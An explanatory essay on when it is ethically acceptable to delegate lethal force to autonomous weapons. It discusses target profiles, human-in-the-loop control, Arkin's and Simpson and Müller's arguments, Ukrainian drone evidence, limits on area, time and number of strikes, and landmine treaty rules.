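# When it is ethically acceptable to let machines act on their own: lethal force, predictability and human control

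## What a person hands over to a machine

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Some are old and simple, such as sea mines that explode on contact with a hull. In 1907 states agreed that such mines must become harmless once their users lose control of them. Newer ones include drones that circle over an area until they detect a radar, and ship guns that shoot down incoming missiles. Scholars have argued about the ethics of these weapons since the early 2000s, and governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014. In November 2026, the Turkish outlet Anews reported, governments extended the talks by two years without settling whether any new rules would be binding.

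Delegation means handing an action to a machine so that no person decides again before the machine carries it out. People also delegate serious actions outside war, such as when an implanted defibrillator gives its shock with no doctor present. Weapons are the central case because their purpose is to destroy or kill, and because the people they harm never agreed to the delegation.

### From activation to attack

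Suppose an officer wants to clear enemy air-defence radars from a valley before aircraft fly through it. She has a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds something to attack and then dives into it. She has to choose what it may attack, where, and for how long. She specifies what it may attack with a target profile, the pattern of sensor data that the machine treats as a target. For her drone, the profile is the radio emission of one type of radar. For other weapons, it can be the shape, heat signature, speed or direction of travel of a type of military vehicle. These examples come from *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the laws of war. The officer sets the area to fifteen kilometres of valley and the time to ninety minutes, then activates the weapon.

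From then on the sequence runs without her. Sensors measure physical quantities such as heat, light, movement, weight, sound or radio waves. Software compares the measurements with the profile, and the drone dives when they match closely enough. Neil Davison, a scientific and policy adviser at the ICRC, explains in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* that the vehicle or the victim triggers the strike, not the user.

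At activation the officer knows the type of target, the edges of the area, the length of the window, how many drones she has launched, and whatever she has learned from reconnaissance about the people in the valley. She does not know which radar the drone will hit, or exactly when or where. Those facts first appear in the drone's data, after her last decision. Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law, treats this as the defining feature of autonomous weapons. The test in its *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* is whether sensor processing after the human decision determines the exact object, time and place.

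If civilian mechanics have parked beside the radar, the drone's radio receiver cannot detect them, and nobody registers that they are there. The drone has only a match, a time and a position. At the moment of attack, a comparison between a few measurements and a stored pattern takes the officer's place, and anything the sensors do not measure plays no part in that comparison.

Israel told the Geneva talks in 2018 that humans are always the ones who decide. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) compares this statement with eleven other official definitions and positions. The ICRC, which wants new prohibitions, agrees that a human always makes the decision to launch, but it disagrees with Israel about how much a single decision may cover. The officer's decision covered a class of objects in a valley over ninety minutes, without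 singling out any particular radar.

The ICRC holds that each attack begins when the user activates the weapon, because no human assessment can follow activation. In its view, the user must make sure at that moment that every strike the weapon might carry out will be lawful, whatever triggers it and wherever or whenever it happens within the allowed area and time. The ICRC concedes that lawyers disagree about when an attack begins. If it is right, a wider area or a longer period makes the user's task harder, because there are more possible strikes to foresee.

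### Approving, stopping, or neither

Weapons differ in how much of this sequence a person can still affect once it is under way.

Under one arrangement, the machine may search for, recognise and track targets, but a person must approve each attack before it fires. According to the ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), some armed sentry guns could identify targets by themselves, but as far as the ICRC knew, the ones that armed forces had deployed still needed a remote operator's authorisation to shoot. Writers on the subject say that the human is "in the loop", and the US Defense Department calls such weapons semi-autonomous.

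Under another arrangement, the weapon attacks without a person's approval unless a supervisor stops it, so doing nothing is a form of consent. The human is said to be "on the loop", and the American term for such a weapon is "operator-supervised". According to the ICRC, almost all autonomous weapons now in use have a human supervisor who watches in real time and can step in. Most of them attack missiles, radars or warships, in places where civilians are absent or behind barriers. Mines are the exception, and their consequences for civilians are much worse.

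Finally, some weapons operate without human intervention, perhaps because the radio link is gone or nobody is watching. In February 2025 Russia fielded the V2U, a loitering munition that Ukrainian intelligence described as autonomous. Its onboard sensors and software can reportedly find, select and attack targets where jamming has cut off radio control, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an analysis in the American law and policy journal Just Security. The Israeli Harpy, which could detect and destroy radar emitters in the early 1990s, arguably belonged in the same group.

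For an ethical inquiry, it is better to count a weapon as autonomous even if a supervisor can switch it off. If the supervisor does nothing, the sequence in the valley runs exactly as before, and the answer to who judged the particular strike is the same. The American directive of 2023 counts supervised weapons as autonomous, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported. The Dutch government's narrower 2017 definition implied that an off-switch excludes a weapon, since it covered only attacks that nobody can halt after launch. An encyclopedia entry, *Warfare* (2026), explains the wider usage with the example of a sentry gun, which a commander can switch off but which selects and engages targets itself while it is on. The same entry classes the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome as entirely out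 of the loop, because people are so much less able than the machine to monitor and react.

It can also be unclear which attacks a person has approved. The US directive that defines semi-autonomous weapons lets an operator select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, as well as a single target. An article in Just Security describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm at a formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The article argues that if the drones then search the area for single tanks, the chain of human judgement behind those attacks has probably broken. It also argues that the Pentagon, which was reviewing the directive in 2026, should say how tightly bounded a target group must be.

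The same weapon can also be used with different degrees of human control. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, and they can complete a whole mission by themselves. Its chief executive said in 2023 that, in practice, the operator makes the final decision on each target. Only a rule of use, and perhaps a software setting, separates these two ways of operating, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how much control the operator had in a given attack. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya that attacked convoys and retreating fighters with no data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously, but the manufacturer disputes this.

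### What falls outside the definition

A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon, because its crew watches through a camera and chooses the target and when to attack, so nobody has delegated the attack. A decision-support system is not an autonomous weapon either, because the software only recommends targets or actions to a person, who then decides. A poor recommendation can lead to a death just as a false match can, but a person chose to act on it, and the moral problem is how good that choice was.

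Autonomy in functions other than target selection does not count either. If a missile steers itself, or locks on to a target a person has already picked, that person has still made the selection. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025 is a borderline case. Its small drones struck airfields deep inside Russia and could adjust their flight and identify targets by computer vision after losing the radio signal. Operators still chose the final target groups on their screens.

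Spiderweb also shows that a weapon can use a good deal of AI without being autonomous in this sense. A landmine, by contrast, contains no AI, and its target profile may be just a certain weight on a pressure plate, yet it goes through every step from activation to attack. The ICRC and Article 36 both accept that mines fit the description, although the working text in Geneva excludes them because other treaties cover them. Machine learning changes the matching step, because the software builds its own model of a target from examples and people may find it very hard to predict what will match.

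Some governments define autonomous weapons far more narrowly. The British definition in 2018 covered only systems that could understand "higher-level intent and direction". France described them in 2016 as weapons that did not yet exist. In 2018 China listed five features, including that nobody can terminate the device and that it learns beyond what humans expect. Taddeo and Blanchard object that a state can renounce weapons defined this way without giving up anything it owns or plans to build. Their objection is strong. The officer's drone in the valley meets none of these definitions, even though it strikes a target she never saw.

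### The rules every strike must meet

International humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to rifles. Four of its rules come up constantly in the debate:

- *Distinction* means that attackers may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians: a crew may fire on a truck that is taking soldiers to the front, but not on the same model of truck when a fleeing family is in it.
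- *Proportionality* forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, such as bringing down a full apartment block to kill one lookout on the roof.
- *Precautions* are the duty to do what is feasible to verify targets and to avoid or reduce civilian harm, so that a crew who can wait for a market to close before striking the arms depot beside it should wait.
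- The protection of people *hors de combat* forbids attacks on anyone who is out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or sickness, for example a soldier who has dropped his rifle and raised his hands.

Each of these can depend on something that changes between activation and strike. The truck may take on different passengers, the market may fill up, or the soldier who was a lawful target a minute earlier may surrender. A military radar remains a military radar for the whole ninety minutes, which is one reason the valley is an easy case, though even there the mechanics may arrive.

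### The ethical question

In 2018 the ICRC asked whether the principles of humanity and the public conscience can allow computer-controlled processes to replace human decisions on the use of force, even when a weapon complies with the law. That broad question invites a yes or no answer. The sequence in the valley suggests that it is easier to ask which decisions people may make in advance and in general terms, and which a person must make about the particular case.

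Armies have always decided some things in general terms. A commander who orders troops to fire on any vehicle that crosses a certain bridge has decided about a class of vehicles, much as the officer decided about a class of radars. But a soldier has to carry out that order, and may notice a stretcher in the back of the truck before firing. Delegating the shot to a machine removes the person who could notice. This seems to matter little when the target is an incoming missile, since a person could see hardly anything in the last seconds that would be a reason to spare it. It may matter much more when the target is a human being, because a soldier might see many reasons not to fire.

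Philosophers, lawyers, governments and the ICRC have proposed a number of conditions for acceptable delegation, which overlap and which different people weigh differently:

- a sufficient reason to delegate at all, such as fewer civilian deaths or the safety of one's own soldiers
- bounded delegation, in which people fix in advance the type of target, the place, the time and the number of actions
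- predictability, meaning that the users can foresee what the system will do, and with what effects, in the circumstances where they use it
- protection of civilians and of people *hors de combat* that is at least as good as the law demands
- respect for human dignity, which on some accounts depends on how a person comes to be killed as well as on who is killed
- human control sufficient to direct the effects and to keep someone answerable for them, which the debate calls "meaningful human control"

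The ICRC concluded in 2018 that concerns about human agency, responsibility and dignity, taken together, might rule out autonomous weapons that target people and might also limit those that target objects whose destruction puts lives at risk.

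## The reasons for delegating and when they are good enough

Some attacks happen too fast for a person to decide how to respond. Ships' close-in defence guns, for example, shoot down incoming missiles by themselves. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology and a leading advocate of research on autonomous weapons, expects the same problem elsewhere. In a paper for the UN's Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA, 2017), he argues that as weapons become faster and more complex, slow human decisions will increasingly limit what they can do.

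Commanders also want a robot to carry on with its mission when its radio link fails, as a soldier does after losing contact with headquarters. *Without GPS and constant communication*, a September 2026 report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, describes jamming as one of the main drivers of autonomy in drones and missiles.

Another reason to delegate is to protect one's own soldiers. Robots can take their places on the most dangerous missions, and fewer soldiers can do the same job. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, also argues that if fewer young people have to make decisions about killing, fewer will come home traumatised or guilty of wrongdoing.

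Soldiers' safety, jamming and speed are all real reasons to delegate, but they support less delegation than they seem to. Remote control takes the pilot out of the aircraft, so soldiers' safety is mainly a reason for uncrewed weapons. It is a reason for autonomous ones only where remote control fails or keeps the operator close to the front. Jamming means a drone needs a plan for losing its link, but that plan could be to break off and come down in an empty field. Speed matters when people would die during a delay, but much less when the target is a truck that will still be there in ten minutes.

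They also all concern the side that uses the weapon. Arkin's more ambitious reason concerns civilians on the other side.

### Arkin's case for the better soldier

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin starts from how soldiers behave, citing a US Army survey, published in 2006, of soldiers and marines who had served in Iraq. About a tenth said they had hit or kicked a civilian, or damaged property, when they did not need to. Seventeen per cent agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Fewer than half said they would report a team member for unethical behaviour. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat civilians, and violations were also more common among those who had lost a team member. Arkin concludes that it is unrealistic to expect ordinary people to keep to the laws of war under such conditions, even with training.

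A machine does not have to share human soldiers' weaknesses, the best example being fear for one's own life. A soldier at a checkpoint who cannot tell whether an approaching car carries a family or a bomb has a strong reason to shoot early. A robot can wait until the evidence is clear, because if it waits too long the army loses a machine rather than a soldier. Designers can also leave out anger and the wish for revenge. Arkin adds that people under stress tend to fit new information to what they already believe, which may have contributed to the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the American cruiser *Vincennes* in 1988. A machine could combine data from many sensors without this bias. It could also record the actions of the soldiers beside it, who might behave better if they knew.

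Arkin concludes in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* that if a robot can keep to humanitarian law better than soldiers do, even imperfectly, using it saves civilian lives, and there may even be a "moral imperative" to use it. He points out that Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, had seen a moral imperative to use precision-guided munitions in cities. The parallel is a good one. A commander who can destroy the same target in two ways and picks the one that kills more bystanders owes them an explanation, and preferring that a human do it seems a weak one.

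Arkin nevertheless supported a moratorium on autonomous weapons until they met international standards, and he expected them to work alongside soldiers in narrow situations. His laboratory built a prototype of what he calls an ethical governor and tested it in simulation. This software permits an attack only if a commander's order requires it and no coded prohibition forbids it. In his UNODA paper, he wrote that such technology was probably a decade or two away from battlefield use.

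The survey Arkin cites is disturbing, but it mostly measures attitudes, blows and damaged property, so it gives no rate of unlawful killing to compare with a machine's. A bigger weakness is that the survey comes from a counterinsurgency, where fighters and civilians mix, while Arkin expects his robots to become usable in wars between states and says that counterinsurgency is not a short-term goal. His evidence of human failure therefore comes from the kind of war in which the robots would help least for now. The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus makes a similar point in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (2022), arguing that autonomous weapons will not replace soldiers like for like because they cannot tell combatants from civilians. A robot that hunts tanks, for example, would not replace an angry soldier at a checkpoint.

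Some of the reasons Arkin lists for civilian deaths in war are also motives of the people who give the orders, including ethnic cleansing, collective punishment and killing because it helps the war effort. A machine feels no hatred, but it would carry out such a plan for someone who does unless its software prevented it, and the people giving the orders may control that software.

### Whose risk goes down, and whose goes up

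Arkin argues that a weapon is better if it causes fewer deaths. Many philosophers object that a smaller total can still involve an unfair burden on a few people. In *Just War and Robots’ Killings* (2015), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that concern but still defend the weapons. They ask what level of risk an army may fairly impose on civilians who never agreed to it.

Simpson and Müller borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman in which each of 20 million people faces a 1 in 500,000 chance of death, so 40 will die if nobody acts. They add policy G to Lenman's policies E and F.

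| Policy | Who then faces what risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| E | All 20 million: 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| F | 19 million: 1 in 19 million; the other 1 million: 1 in 100,000 | 11 |
| G | 10 million: none; the other 10 million: 1 in 1 million | 10 |

F saves more people than E, but does so by making a million people five times less safe than they were, and those people can reasonably object. Under G nobody is worse off than before, although half the population gains more than the other half. Simpson and Müller think a good autonomous weapon would be like G. The army that sends it would no longer risk its own soldiers, and civilians on the other side would face less risk than they did from human troops. A fairer policy would spread the same ten deaths over everyone, but they think this option is unavailable here because the robot inevitably takes its own side's soldiers out of danger.

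A force with autonomous weapons must put civilians at lower risk of wrongful death than an all-human force would, and that risk must also be as low as the technology allows. If both requirements are met, an occasional wrongful death does not rule the weapons out. Simpson and Müller compare this with building a dam above a village that floods. The dam creates a new danger because it might burst, but the villagers still gain if their overall risk of drowning falls.

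This affects how much some of the reasons above count. Simpson and Müller consider it impermissible for an army to make its own soldiers safer by making foreign civilians less safe. They note that others disagree and would let soldiers shift some risk to civilians. Simpson and Müller's view seems right for civilians who have done nothing to bring the danger on themselves.

Simpson and Müller do not resolve the difficulty that a fall in the average risk can hide a policy F. One of their examples is a weapon that patrols areas held by Islamic State and attacks pick-up trucks with a machine gun mounted on the back. Suppose it spares many families whom soldiers would have hit, but sometimes mistakes a farmer's truck with a pump on the back for a gun truck. This makes the average civilian safer but not the farmer. Simpson and Müller hold that an army must be able to justify a risk to each person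 who bears it, so somebody would have to check the figures for farmers separately.

### Better than whom?

The meaning of "better than a human" depends on which human is the benchmark. A post on the Blog of the APA argues that a state must use autonomous weapons once they match the average performance of systems with a human in the loop, such as crewed drones. Arkin compares robots with soldiers in comparable circumstances, including their fear and exhaustion. Christian Enemark, a professor of international relations, objects to both kinds of benchmark in *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, his evidence to a British parliamentary committee, because they take human frailty as the standard and ignore how far people could improve. If soldiers began to behave worse, worse machines would also meet these benchmarks.

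Whether a machine is safer than soldiers depends on which soldiers it is compared with and what equipment they have. Suppose average crews wrongly harm a civilian in 4 of every 100 attacks, the best trained crews in 2, and the best trained crews in only 1 when they have the machine's sensors and can read its warnings. A machine that does so in 3 is safer than average crews but more dangerous than the best crews, even when they don't have its sensors. An army that cited only the comparison with average crews to justify using the machine would be telling the truth but choosing the more dangerous option.

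The third comparison matters most, because much of the machine's advantage does not depend on delegation. If software can recognise an ambulance better than a gunner can, it can be used to alert the gunner. A remote crew does not fear for its life either, so it can wait at the checkpoint just as the robot can. Arkin partly answers this by pointing out that remote crews have also committed abuses, and he cites historians and psychologists who think that distance makes killing easier by hiding its results. That is a reason to compare the machine with real remote crews, and perhaps to train them differently, but it does not show that the machine would do better.

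So the right baseline is probably the best alternative the commander could use. If the radio link works, that alternative is a trained person with the same sensors and some time. If jamming has cut the link, it may be artillery, a soldier on foot, or no attack. Simpson and Müller's second requirement supports nearly the same baseline, since risk is not as low as the technology allows if adding a person would lower it further.

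### What drones in Ukraine show

The most quoted field figures come from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They concern small drones that a pilot flies through a video feed, which Ukrainian companies have fitted with software that guides them over the last stretch of the flight. Breaking Defense (2025), an American defence outlet, reported a "three- or four-fold" rise in hits in March of that year. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, an April 2026 article on the same research, reported that self-guidance raised hit rates from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. One or two drones per target were often enough, instead of eight or nine.

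A large gain is plausible because the software can keep a drone flying towards its target after the pilot loses the video link. Jamming and terrain often break that link just before impact, when the drone flies low. Velhan, in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, describes a system called TFL-1 that takes over for the final 400 to 500 metres.

CSIS based its account on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military personnel and manufacturers. The interviewees know the drones well, but some of them sell the drones, and interviews are weaker evidence than a trial comparing the same missions flown with and without the software. A member of a drone unit was less impressed, telling Euromaidan Press, a Ukrainian outlet, that AI targeting was still "raw, unfinished tech" and coped badly with vehicles on uneven ground. The Decoder, by contrast, reports that the most widely used system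 can follow targets moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour. Both reports could be accurate if they describe different products or different months.

A larger problem is that these figures measure a different task. The pilot still chose the target in most of these cases, so the drones are not autonomous weapons in the sense used here. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a June 2025 analysis from the Institute for the Study of War, notes that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for jobs such as identifying a target. A hit rate measures how often drones reached the targets they were aimed at, so if a pilot picked a civilian van by mistake, striking it counts as a hit. Better steering may still protect bystanders, since fewer drones veer off and explode somewhere else, but the hit rate doesn't measure that benefit.

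By 2026 some Ukrainian drones had moved closer to real delegation. Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, reports analysts' comments to the BBC on the Hornet, a drone that finds and tracks targets itself after launch towards a chosen area. Nick Brown of the defence intelligence company Janes said that Ukraine could launch hundreds of them towards a rough area more than 100 miles away. Analysts credit them with greater range and accuracy against Russian supply vehicles. These claims don't show whether the drones hit fewer civilian vehicles than a crew would have hit on the same roads, which is the comparison that matters for Arkin's argument. One expert told UNN that an error on a long autonomous flight could endanger civilians or friendly forces, and he expected operators to remain necessary.

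### When strikes become cheaper

Higher hit rates also let an army attack more targets with the same number of drones. An army that needs nine drones for each target can hit 100 targets with 900 drones, but if it needs only one or two, it can hit 450 to 900. The Australian Army Research Centre describes drones in general as striking at no risk to the operator and at a cost that upsets the usual economics of war. People tend to do more of something when it becomes cheap and safe for them, so armies may strike more often.

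This can undo a gain in accuracy. Suppose an air force makes 100 strikes a year and each wrongfully kills 0.2 people on average, so 20 people die. It then buys an autonomous weapon that halves the harm per strike to 0.1. Because the new strikes are cheap, it makes 300 of them:

- before: 100 strikes × 0.2 = 20 wrongful deaths
- after: 300 strikes × 0.1 = 30 wrongful deaths

Total wrongful harm has risen by half, even though each strike is safer. In general, if the weapon halves the harm per strike, total harm rises whenever the number of strikes more than doubles. The weapon also fails Simpson and Müller's first requirement, because r1 and r2 measure the risk from all of a force's operations, and r2 is now one and a half times r1 if the same civilians live under both campaigns.

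The tripling is an assumption, and the sum leaves out whatever the extra strikes replace. If 200 of them replace artillery attacks that wrongfully killed 0.3 people each on average, the old total was 80 wrongful deaths and the new one is 30. A full count has to include both the attacks the machine replaces and those that happen only because of it.

A defender of the weapon can reply that the problem in this example is the policy on using force, not the machine. The machine worked as its makers promised, and it would have cut deaths from 20 to 10 if the number of strikes had stayed the same. Someone in the air force or the government chose to triple the strikes. Leveringhaus similarly argues that more armed conflict is not worse in itself, because it matters whether the additional wars are just. He also doubts that anyone can know whether a weapon causes wars, since nobody can observe what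 would have happened without it.

The reply is right about where the blame lies, but it does not settle whether to delegate. That decision is part of policy on the use of force, and the people who make it can often foresee how their side will use a cheap weapon. Sometimes cheapness is the reason they give. Arkin's list of military motives in the UNODA paper begins with force multiplication, which lets one soldier do the work of many. An army that counts this as a benefit must also take the extra strikes into account. The reply works much better for a government that binds itself to a fixed number of strikes, or to only the targets it would have attacked anyway.

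Several critics think the pressure goes beyond the number of strikes. In *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, Bellaby (2021) summarises the philosopher Peter Asaro's argument that taking people out of the fighting makes wars easier to start. Enemark fears that machines could attack and respond faster than leaders can follow, so that conflicts escalate even though each incident does less unjust harm. Leveringhaus mentions the hypothesis that precise weapons make armies reckless, because they trust the technology in crowded places where they would otherwise hold back. None of this is proven, but Simpson and Müller themselves consider the worry that such power makes war too likely a serious one, and they present their requirements as necessary but not sufficient to justify a weapon. The dam in their analogy protects villagers from a flood that was coming anyway, but if a war would not have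 happened without the robots, civilians should compare their risk with the risk they would face in peacetime.

### What a sufficient reason must show

A reason for delegation has to apply to the action in question. The need to respond within seconds can be a reason to delegate the decision to shoot down a missile, but not the decision to attack a house that a patrol could watch all afternoon. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher and prominent critic of these weapons, accepts in *Robots and respect* that the usual criticisms do not rule out constrained uses against particular sorts of targets. He still thinks use against infantry or insurgents in cities is unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future, and he has a further objection about respect for the person killed. Evidence also has to match the use, so a good record against radars does not show that a weapon would perform well against people.

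An army that delegates lethal force to a machine must also show that no less risky means would work. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a technology executive who once chaired Ukraine's AI committee, told Euromaidan Press that Russia had countered jamming by attaching fibre-optic cables to its drones, and that this worked far better than the AI approach. A cable lets the pilot see the drone's video and control the drone until impact. It also limits where the drone can fly, so cabled drones will not replace a Hornet that travels 100 miles. But an army that cites jamming as its reason for delegating should be able to explain why a cable, another route or a later attack would not work.

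The reason for delegating must also take into account the interests of the people exposed to the weapon, both in each strike and across all strikes. In the valley with the air-defence radars, the officer has a serious reason, which is to protect the crews who will fly through it. But that reason would be weak if a drone with a camera and a working link could destroy the radars in time, because the drone's operator might see the mechanics and wait for them to leave. If jamming rules that out and the alternative is to shell the site, the loitering munition may well be the safest choice for the mechanics too. If the only alternative is to send the aircraft by a longer route, using the weapon puts the mechanics at greater risk to shorten the pilots' trip, and on Simpson and Müller's view that is not a good enough reason.

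## Limits on targets, place, time and number of attacks

Even if the officer in the valley has a good enough reason to send her loitering munition, she still has to decide what it may attack on its own, where, for how long and how many times.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC studied such limits together and held an expert workshop on them in 2019. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) sorts the measures into controls on the weapon's settings, controls on its surroundings, and supervision by people who can intervene. Supervision requires a working link and an alert supervisor. The other controls can work without either, so they matter most for a weapon that flies on unsupervised.

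### What each limit settles beforehand

The officer settles whether the target is military before launch by limiting the type of target. Every radar of the model she chose belongs to an air-defence unit, so the drone only has to match an emission. If she had told it to attack trucks, a person or machine would have had to distinguish an ammunition truck from a baker's van, which may not be possible by comparing shapes and heat. The target profile also has to be narrow enough to exclude other types of object. "Large vehicle with a hot engine" fits a coach as well as a tank, even if the officer meant only tanks.

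The limit on area determines which surroundings she has to know about. She can study reconnaissance pictures of fifteen kilometres of valley and put a clinic on a list of places the drone must not strike, but she could hardly do this for a whole province. The limit on duration keeps her information current, since the road probably looks much the same ninety minutes after the last picture but may be full of people the next morning.

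A cap on the number of attacks limits the damage when a machine chooses targets badly, though it doesn't improve the machine's choices. A drone that explodes on its target can make only one mistaken attack, while a gun with a full magazine can make many. Boulanin and colleagues also expect users to know what kind of munitions a weapon carries, because a larger warhead endangers people further from the target.

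Commanders can also keep civilians away. At sea and in the air they can declare and enforce exclusion zones, and on land they can put up barriers and signs or broadcast warnings. If this works, it matters much less that the machine cannot recognise a civilian. Keeping civilians away is hardest in towns, where a mistake would also do the most harm.

The study applied these measures to fictional missions on land, at sea and in the air, and found no single combination that suited them all. Where one control is weak, others have to be tighter. For example, if the enemy can jam the link to the weapon and so prevent supervision, the user may need a narrower list of targets and a fail-safe that makes the weapon return, shut down or destroy itself when it leaves its area or its time runs out.

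The experts at the workshop disagreed about how long such limits would be necessary. Some thought that only the state of the technology limits autonomy, so users could relax their control as weapons became more sophisticated. Others thought that the law requires people to make certain judgements however good the machine is. Both sides accepted all three groups of controls as a minimum.

### How the same software becomes more dangerous

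A simple calculation with invented figures shows how much the settings matter. It concerns a weapon that searches for military trucks to attack and mistakes 1 per cent of the civilian vehicles it encounters for targets.

Expected wrongful attacks = civilian vehicles encountered × chance that the software mistakes each one for a target

| Search area | Size | Civilian vehicles per square km | Vehicles encountered | Expected wrongful attacks |
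|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote valley | 2 square km | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Busy district | 100 square km | 5 | 500 | 5 |

"Expected" here means the average over many missions. In the valley, the army should expect one wrongful attack in about 500 missions. In the busy district, it should expect five on every mission, unless a cap stops the weapon earlier. The software and its error rate are the same in both places, but the expected number is 2,500 times higher in the district because the area is 50 times larger and the traffic 50 times denser.

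A longer mission has a similar effect. If one more civilian vehicle drives into the remote valley every hour and the weapon stays active for ten hours, it encounters 10.2 vehicles instead of 0.2. The expected number of wrongful attacks rises to about 0.1, roughly fifty times the original figure, even though the area has not changed.

If the weapon in the busy district has only one warhead, it can no longer make five wrongful attacks, but its one attack may well be wrongful. If the software recognises nine of ten enemy trucks in the district, it will find about fourteen matches, five of which are civilian. A weapon that picks one at random has more than a one-in-three chance of hitting a civilian. A cap on each weapon also does little to limit the total number of attacks if an army launches 300 weapons, so the cap has to cover the whole operation.

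A lower error rate reduces the number of civilian vehicles mistaken for targets, as a smaller area does, but the improvement would have to be enormous to remove the need for limits. For the busy district to be as safe as the valley, the software would have to mistake only one civilian vehicle in 250,000, instead of one in 100. This calculation also assumes that the error rate is the same in both places, so testers would have to measure it in each.

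The busy district also raises a legal problem. The ICRC considers an attack indiscriminate if the user activates a weapon against military vehicles, such as troop carriers, when the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes. A commander who expects five such strikes could not justify the mission by citing the nine enemy trucks.

### A ship's gun and a landmine

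Many warships carry a close-in gun as a last defence against missiles. It can fire by itself under the crew's watch, with limits on nearly everything it does. It fires at fast objects that approach the ship, and few civilian objects move like an anti-ship missile. Its range is short. The crew can switch it on when they expect an attack and off when the ship enters a harbour, where stray rounds could hit people. According to Boulanin and colleagues, armed forces also use radar and radio to warn civilian ships and aircraft to stay out of the area while autonomous air defences are active. The gun may fire many rounds, but a mistaken burst does little harm if nobody is nearby.

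An anti-personnel landmine meets the limits on place and number of attacks even better than the gun does, because it acts at a single spot and explodes only once. But its target profile is a footstep, which can be a child's as well as a soldier's, and it may remain active for years after the war ends. By then, the people who laid it may be dead or living in another country. Strict limits on place and number of attacks therefore do not make a weapon acceptable if anyone can trigger it and nobody has limited how long it stays active.

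Armies tried to control the surroundings of minefields with fences and warning signs, but Boulanin and colleagues conclude that these measures were ineffective at reducing the risk to civilians. The preamble to the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, reprinted in National Academies Press' *The Ottawa Convention and Amended Protocol II*, describes anti-personnel mines as killing or maiming hundreds of people every week, mostly civilians and especially children.

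Before that ban, governments had tried to put numbers on how long a mine may stay dangerous. They did so in 1996 in *Amended Protocol II* to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons also take place. The protocol pays particular attention to remotely delivered mines, which artillery or aircraft scatter over an area, so that nobody knows exactly where each one has landed. UNODA's *CCW Amended Protocol II* notes that a technical annex sets the requirements for self-destruction and self-deactivation. For remotely delivered anti-personnel mines they are:

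- Mines must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in ten may fail to do so.
- A back-up feature must disable mines that fail to destroy themselves, so that no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days.

If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, the rule allows up to 1,000 to fail to blow themselves up in the first month, and up to 10 to remain able to kill someone after four months. Engineers can test a batch of mines against these failure rates, which makes the rule unusually clear for one about weapons that act on their own. But it limits only how long the mines stay active, so during those first weeks they still explode under anyone who steps on them.

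The Mine Ban Treaty went further and banned anti-personnel mines altogether for its members. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice of withdrawal. They argued that they needed every available means of defence against a neighbour that had never joined. Their withdrawal shows that governments may give up even a complete ban when they feel threatened. All five remain parties to Amended Protocol II, so its limits on duration still bind them.

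### Targets that are military by nature

Under the law, an object can become a military objective in several ways. Some objects, such as tanks, warships, military radars and missiles, are military by nature. Others make an effective contribution to military action because of their location, like a hill that overlooks a road, or their use, like a hotel housing troops. A bridge that enemy forces are about to cross can be a military objective because of its purpose, meaning its intended future use. In every case, destroying, capturing or neutralising the object must also offer a definite military advantage at the time.

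The ICRC wants a treaty to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. It reasons that the user can judge a strike in advance only if the target's legal status is unlikely to change before the weapon strikes. A hostile submarine, for example, will still be a warship an hour later, and its sonar signature and shape help distinguish it from a merchant ship.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries military personnel and then returns to purely civilian use. Suppose a commander sees soldiers board the bus at noon and activates a weapon that searches for buses of that model. The soldiers get off at one o'clock, and at two the bus is taking children home from school. The weapon can identify the bus correctly and still carry out an unlawful attack. Better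 recognition software would not prevent this, because only the people using the bus have changed.

Governments have gone back and forth on this restriction. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a working text from the expert group in Geneva, says states should limit the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements, and should confine the weapons to a defined perimeter and to "military objects". The ICRC treats this as an earlier version of its own restriction, but the phrase is looser, because a government could argue that a bus full of soldiers is a military object while they are on board. By the summer of 2026 the restriction was gone from the group's draft report, and in August the ICRC asked states to restore it with the words "by nature" and to ban weapons that target people.

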